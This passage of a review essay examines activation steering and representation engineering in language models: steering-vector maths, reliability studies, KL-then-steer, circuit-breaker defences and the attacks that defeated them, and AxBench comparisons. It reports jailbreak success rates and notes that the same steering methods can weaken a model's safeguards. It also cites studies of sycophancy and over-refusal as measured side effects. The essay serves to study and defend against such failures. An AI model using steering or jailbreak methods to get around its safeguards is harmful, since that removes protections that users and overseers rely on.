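$$R' = (1, 2) + 0.5\,(3, -1) = (2.5,\ 1.5),$$

which scores 6 and so lies much closer to the positive examples.

A developer may want to remove the concept instead. This means subtracting only the part of $R$ that lies along $v$:

$$R' = R - \frac{R \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v = (1, 2) - \frac{1}{10}(3, -1) = (0.7,\ 2.1).$$

The result is perpendicular to $v$ and scores exactly 0. Tigges and colleagues' sentiment experiment relied on this kind of removal.

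With $\alpha = 2$, steering gives (7, 0). The activation's length grows from 2.24 to 7, longer than any of the four examples, and its second number falls from 2 to 0. If that number encoded something else, such as the topic of the sentence, steering has erased that information. Later layers learned to work with activations of ordinary size and proportions, so an input like this can make the model produce nonsense.

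Bartoszcze and colleagues explain part of this through "magnitude consistency", meaning that inputs with similar meanings tend to have activations of similar length. Some newer methods, including *Selective Steering* (2026), change an activation's direction but keep its length. In the example, keeping the original length would give (2.24, 0) instead of (7, 0). The second number would still be 0, so a method that preserves length can also destroy information if it turns the activation too far.

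### Other ways to find and apply the direction

Turner and colleagues' Activation Addition needs only one pair of prompts to make a steering vector. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it continued a sentence beginning "I hate you because". The steered model called the other person beautiful. A single pair is quick to try, but the vector also includes any accidental difference between the two prompts.

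Zou and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. The survey's formula applies it directly to the differences between pairs. This can go wrong because the standard procedure first subtracts the average, which is what the mean-difference method keeps. In the worked example, the differences (2, 0) and (4, −2) vary along (1, −1), about 27 degrees away from $v$. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) makes a similar criticism with an idealised case in which every pair differs by the same vector. The mean recovers that vector exactly, but principal component analysis cannot find it because the differences do not vary.

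This criticism applies better to the survey's formula than to the original method. For functions such as honesty, Zou and colleagues reversed the sign of every other difference before the analysis. Reversing the first difference in the example gives (−2, 0) and (4, −2), and the line between those points runs along (3, −1). The analysis still doesn't show which end of the line is positive. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, therefore checks whether the positive examples score higher and flips the vector if they don't.

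Li and colleagues changed selected attention heads rather than whole layers. They ranked the heads by how well a probe could read truthfulness from them, then shifted the activations of the best 48. The survey gives the probe's own weights as the direction of the shift, but Li and colleagues got better results from the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. That direction raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe's weights raised it to 34.8%. A random direction gave 31.2%, so random disturbance doesn't explain the gain.

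All these methods can apply the same push whatever the user asks. If the vector makes a model refuse, the model may refuse harmless requests too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a second vector $c$ as a switch. It represents a type of request, such as hate speech or legal advice. Their method measures how closely the current activation lines up with $c$ and adds the refusal vector only if the result passes a threshold $\theta$:

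$$R' = \begin{cases} R + \alpha v & \text{if similarity}(R, c) > \theta \\ R & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In one example from Lee and colleagues, a small Qwen model with ordinary refusal steering refused to name two countries that use the euro. With the condition added, it answered that question and still refused to write a story that romanticised suicide. How well the condition works depends on the examples used to build it. For harmful requests, Lee and colleagues used 4,050 machine-written prompts covering 45 types of harm.

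Researchers have added many more variants since the survey appeared. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) catalogues methods that rotate activations, adjust the steering strength to the input or use a second network to generate the steering vector. The average of differences remains common, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (November 2026) still preferred it because it was simple and well supported.

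### What the user has to choose

The formula leaves several decisions open. Bartoszcze and colleagues found a wide range of answers in the literature:

| Choice | Range in the survey |
|---|---|
| Prompts | From one contrasting pair to 10,000 contrasting examples |
| Token to read | A single token, such as a yes-or-no answer or the last token, or an average over several |
| Tokens to steer | Only the first token of the response, every token at the same strength, or every token at a diminishing strength |
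| Layer | One middle layer, usually 15 or 16 in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters; a group, such as layers 12 to 24; or all layers |
| Strength | Fixed values from 0.25 to 4, negative values to suppress a concept, or a value calculated while the model runs |

Beyond a certain number, adding prompts improves accuracy only slightly, and the content of the prompts matters more. If the truthful examples happen to use simpler sentences than the false ones, the vector may make the model write simply without making it more truthful. Prompt pairs that differ in only one respect reduce this problem, but they are hard to write for a vague concept such as humour.

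The choice of tokens to steer matters because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Steering the first word to be more cheerful also makes a cheerful second word more likely, and steering the second word adds to that effect. Reducing the steering strength as the response goes on is meant to stop the effect from building up.

Some evidence supports the preference for middle layers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues found that activations for refusal and compliance separated suddenly at layer 10, and that steering worked best around layer 13. But when Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL towards talking about weddings, the effect peaked much earlier, at layer 6 of 48. Most of the studies in the survey used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so layer 15 is at best a starting point for larger models.

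Strengths are even harder to carry over from one study to another, because the vectors have different lengths. Li and colleagues used strengths of 15 and 20, far outside the range in the table, but they measured strength in standard deviations of each head's activations. The survey also cites Panickssery and colleagues for the claim that strengths above 1 cause no visible harm when applied to a single layer. Panickssery and colleagues got fluent text at a strength of 2, but found that larger values made the writing worse and limited the range for that reason.

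No theory exists for choosing these settings, so users mostly find them by trial and error. Lee and colleagues chose the layers and strength for their refusal vector by hand, then used a program to search for the condition's layer and threshold. Most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat, and the search takes most of that time.

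## How reliable is representation engineering, and does it make models more secure?

Settings that work on average can still fail on a particular input. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* that in some datasets steering moves nearly half of the examples the wrong way. They correctly report this finding from *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), but some of their other figures don't match the papers they cite.

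### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested average-difference vectors, the kind Panickssery and colleagues used, by steering Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets. For each question, they calculated the model's raw score for the wanted answer minus its score for the other answer. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line and called its slope the "steerability". If the difference rises steadily from −1 to 2 over that range, the steerability is 1. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the unwanted answer more likely.

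The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative. The answer's label caused some of this variation. Tan and colleagues had balanced the examples so that "A" and "B" marked the wanted answer equally often, as did "Yes" and "No", but many vectors still worked much better when the wanted answer had one particular label. For many datasets, most of the variation was unexplained.

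The same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both models, so the difficulty seems to come more from the concept or the questions than from the model. The vectors usually still worked when the prompt contained new instructions, though less well. They carried over best when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is awkward for a safety tool, because developers often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

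Researchers can now predict some of these failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two properties of the training activations that are associated with reliable steering. The first is how clearly the positive and negative activations separate. The second is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the final vector. (A cosine is 1 for matching directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The cosines in the earlier worked example, 0.95 and 0.99, show close agreement. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) investigates similar measures, including the signal-to-noise ratio. A developer can calculate these measures before steering and discard a poor vector, but still needs another way to control that concept.

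### From multiple choice to free text

Bartoszcze and colleagues say that multiple-choice tests overstate how well steering works, citing *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024). In that study, a corrigibility vector made the model choose corrigible multiple-choice answers but failed to make it behave corrigibly in free text, which is mostly what chatbots produce. Panickssery and colleagues had clearly steered the same behaviour in multiple-choice tests.

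*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* shows that the ranking of methods carries over from multiple choice to free text, but not that their effects are as strong. The average-difference vector came first on most datasets in both formats, with GPT-4 rating the free-text answers from 1 to 10. Every method could have a weaker effect in free text without changing the order.

Newer studies test free text directly. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests sycophancy, refusal and hallucination with 24 open-ended prompts each. Sycophancy responded more consistently to steering on prompts about natural language processing than on political ones, so consistency depends on the topic even within one behaviour. *Where to Steer* (2026) chooses the layer separately for each input. Its steered answers scored above 4.5 out of 5 on average for fluency, repetition and coherence, about the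 same as unsteered answers. This is good evidence that the method avoids the garbled text that strong steering can cause, but these scores don't measure whether the answers are correct.

### What steering costs, and KL-then-steer

Bartoszcze and colleagues say that interventions sometimes lower scores by 15 to 20% on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions that GPT-4 marks. Their warning about side effects is sound, but neither of the two papers they cite gives that figure. In *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024), plain steering lowered Llama 2 7B Chat's score by 4%, 7% or 28%, depending on the strength of the steering. In the second paper, circuit breakers lowered the score by less than 1%, while a rival defence called adversarial training lowered it by about a fifth.

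Stickland and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the cost, called KL-then-steer. They first train the model to answer ordinary requests as if nobody were steering it, and only then steer it. For each batch of requests $x$, the procedure draws a random steering vector $v$ and applies it to the model in training. It then compares that model's next-token probabilities $p_{\theta,v}$ with the original model's probabilities $p_0$ and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the gap:

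$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta,v}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. One batch in eight has no steering, which helps the model keep its normal abilities. This training could in principle make the model immune to all steering, but steering still affected jailbreaks because they look quite different from the 200,000 ordinary training requests.

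The table gives some of the results on jailbreak formats that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Model | Jailbreaks that succeeded | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no steering | 20.3% | 6.53 |
| Original, steering strength 0.5 | 19.3% | 6.05 |
| KL-then-steer, strength 0.5 | 17.7% | 6.43 |
| Fine-tuned for harmlessness, no steering | 14.3% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer plus fine-tuning, strength 0.125 | 13.5% | 6.30 |
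| System prompt urging caution, no steering | 11.6% | 3.54 |

KL-then-steer reduces the side effect, cutting the loss on MT-Bench from 7% to 1.5% at a steering strength of 0.5. Its value as a defence is much less clear. Bartoszcze and colleagues write that it prevents 44% of jailbreaks and preserves performance better than fine-tuning. Stickland and colleagues give the 44% for KL-then-steer combined with fine-tuning, and even that is hard to reconcile with their main table, where the combination cuts successful jailbreaks by a third. Combining it with a lighter form of fine-tuning lowered the jailbreak success rate to 10.6%, about half the original rate, with an MT-Bench score of 6.10. Fine-tuning alone stopped more jailbreaks than KL-then-steer alone at the same MT-Bench score.

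Stickland and colleagues also tried steering only on requests that a separate safety classifier flagged. The original model recovered its full MT-Bench score, but 20.0% of jailbreaks succeeded, almost as many as without steering.

The method did better against sycophancy. On questions where the user suggests an answer, steering the specially trained model cut its agreement with the suggestion from 68% to 35% and raised its accuracy from 28% to 41%. Its MT-Bench score barely changed. Stickland and colleagues recommend steering as an addition to fine-tuning, and advise against relying on their method where a single failure would be unacceptable.

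### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers change the model's weights so that internal states that would have led to a harmful answer no longer do. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained small add-on modules on two sets of text. One set contains harmful answers. The other contains ordinary conversations and, for a model that already refuses harmful requests, examples of correct refusals.

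Let $r$ be the original model's activations and $r'$ those of the model in training. With $h$ for harmful text and $o$ for ordinary text, the training minimises

$$c_h \max\big(0, \cos(r_h, r'_h)\big) + c_o \lVert r_o - r'_o \rVert.$$

The first term reaches zero when the new activations on harmful text are perpendicular to the old ones. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. Bartoszcze and colleagues describe the method as redirecting harmful patterns to "predefined refusal states", but the version Zou and colleagues tested only turns them away from their old direction. Zou and colleagues left the use of a refusal direction to future work.

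They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, with no attack and under nine kinds of attack not used in training. The average compliance rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. These are reductions of 87% and 90%, so the "over 90 percent" in Bartoszcze and colleagues' survey is slightly too high. Adversarial training, which trains a model against a known attack, reduced Mistral's average rate to 31.7%.

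Although scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%, Llama's refusal rate in a test of ordinary user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. The protection was also weaker for kinds of harm unlike those in the training examples.

Reading the activations worked nearly as well as changing them. Zou and colleagues trained a probe to recognise harmful states and stopped the answer as soon as the probe flagged one. On five of the tests, this cut Mistral's average compliance from 80.6% to 14.3%, while circuit breakers cut it to 11.2%. But the attackers didn't know about the probe, and one who did might find a way past it.

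Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon reported a test in which every attack on the protected models succeeded. Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not carry over directly to realistic threats, but saw it as another case of the first tests of a new defence being too optimistic. The original results are good evidence that the defence works against the attacks Zou and colleagues tried, but much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who studies it first.

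### Dual use and unintended harm

The same methods can also weaken a model's safeguards. Bartoszcze and colleagues call for reliable ways to detect tampered representations and to embed beneficial ones irreversibly. Maple co-authored the paper, but the security sections of his finance reports leave out this risk from attackers. The digital signatures discussed in his 2024 finance report would not fully solve the detection problem, because steering doesn't change the signed weights. A check for steering would also have to cover the running system.

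Steering can also do unintended harm. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) concerns misbehaviour that spreads beyond what the steering vector was meant to change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) is about predicting unwanted effects. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) argues that developers can separate the harm to safety from the intended effect and reduce that harm. A bank that buys a steered model should therefore repeat the safety tests after steering, even if the vector only changes the tone.

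### Compared with prompting, fine-tuning and sparse autoencoders

Bartoszcze and colleagues argue that prompting steers a model less powerfully than representation engineering and reveals less about what happens inside it. They say fine-tuning takes more computing power and makes changes that people can't interpret. They also compare representation engineering with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These networks find features without labelled examples, but Bartoszcze and colleagues consider them resource-intensive and poor at identifying steering vectors.

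Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested these approaches side by side on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

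which counts as zero if any of the three scores is zero. A fluent answer that ignores the instruction therefore gets nothing. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and tested the best one on the other half. They also measured how well each method detected concepts in existing text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
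|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, which trains changes to activations | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Average difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The simple methods detect concepts very well but steer the model poorly. The probe is among the best detectors but has the lowest steering score in the table, which fits the earlier warning that a probe may find information the model doesn't use. Wu and colleagues invented ReFT-r1, so they had no obvious reason to favour prompting over it.

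How much worse representation engineering performs than other methods depends partly on whether it includes LoReFT. Wu and colleagues treat LoReFT as fine-tuning, while Bartoszcze and colleagues count it as representation engineering. Under Bartoszcze and colleagues' definition, the best representation engineering method ranks second to prompting and ahead of ordinary fine-tuning.

How prompting compares with steering also depends on the concept. It is easy to ask a model to mention a bridge, but much harder to word a prompt that makes it resist jailbreaks. In Stickland and colleagues' experiments, the cautious system prompt stopped more jailbreaks than steering did, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests to be useful. A prompt against sycophancy reduced agreement with the user's suggestion from 71% to 56%, while plain steering reduced it to 41%. Prompting is therefore the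 better first choice for controlling a topic, while the case for steering is stronger for behaviours that are hard to change by instruction.

Bartoszcze and colleagues say that representation engineering works better on larger models, although most of the experiments they surveyed used Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. AxBench gives this claim little support. Between the 2-billion and 9-billion versions of Gemma 2, the average-difference method's score stayed at about 0.24, while prompting's score rose from about 0.71 to 1.07. Two small models are too few to be conclusive, but these results suggest that prompting's advantage may grow with model size.

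Sparse autoencoders have since produced better results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select and name the features, and came close to LoRA's score on AxBench. Much of the earlier failure seems to have come from choosing the wrong features. LoRA itself scored well below prompting, however, so sparse autoencoders still trail prompting.

### The rival survey, and which problems have moved

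Wehner and colleagues describe *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* as the first comprehensive survey of the field, though Bartoszcze and colleagues call theirs the first study to review it. Wehner and colleagues drew on more than 130 papers and found that representation engineering controlled the target concept better than prompting in 18 comparisons and worse in 7. Compared with fine-tuning, it did better in 18, equally well in 3 and worse in 5.

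This tally conflicts with AxBench, which Wehner and colleagues cite as an exception. They warn that most of the comparisons come from papers proposing a representation method, which biases the count towards such methods, and that failed experiments are less likely to be published. AxBench deserves more weight on topical concepts because it ran all the methods on the same tasks, but it doesn't cover truthfulness or refusal, which many papers in the tally cover.

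The two surveys identify largely the same problems. Both call for common tests, better performance on unfamiliar inputs, less damage to general ability, and methods for concepts that are not linear. Bartoszcze and colleagues give more space to missing theory, to models that handle images and video, and to tampering. Wehner and colleagues are stronger on research practice. Only 35% of the papers they reviewed reported how steering affected the model's general abilities. They ask researchers to publish failures, show the spread of results as well as the average, and test more model sizes. They also think developers should include steering in safety tests of open-weight models, which outsiders can easily modify.

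Evaluation has advanced the most since the two surveys appeared. The free-text studies of 2026 examine behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal, which AxBench leaves out. Methods for choosing a layer have also improved. In February 2025, Bartoszcze and colleagues described exhaustive search as the fallback, whereas *Where to Steer* selects a layer for each input. Theory has made partial progress. The geometry of the training activations now helps to predict which vectors will work, but theory doesn't yet provide a general rule for choosing the layer, strength and examples together.

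Developers also use steering to manage a model's character. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes persona vectors, which represent traits of a model's personality. The method needs only a written description of a trait. It automatically collects activations with and without the trait, and the difference between their averages is the vector. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait or to suppress an unwanted change after fine-tuning. Automation saves much of the work of writing contrasting examples, but a poor description can still produce a vector for the wrong trait.

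Later researchers combined ten such vectors, one for each end of the five personality dimensions commonly used in psychology. This is relevant to the problem, raised in both surveys, that vectors for different concepts can interfere with one another. However, personality traits are a fairly easy test. A bank that wanted its chatbot to be truthful, private and resistant to jailbreaks at once would need evidence on that combination.
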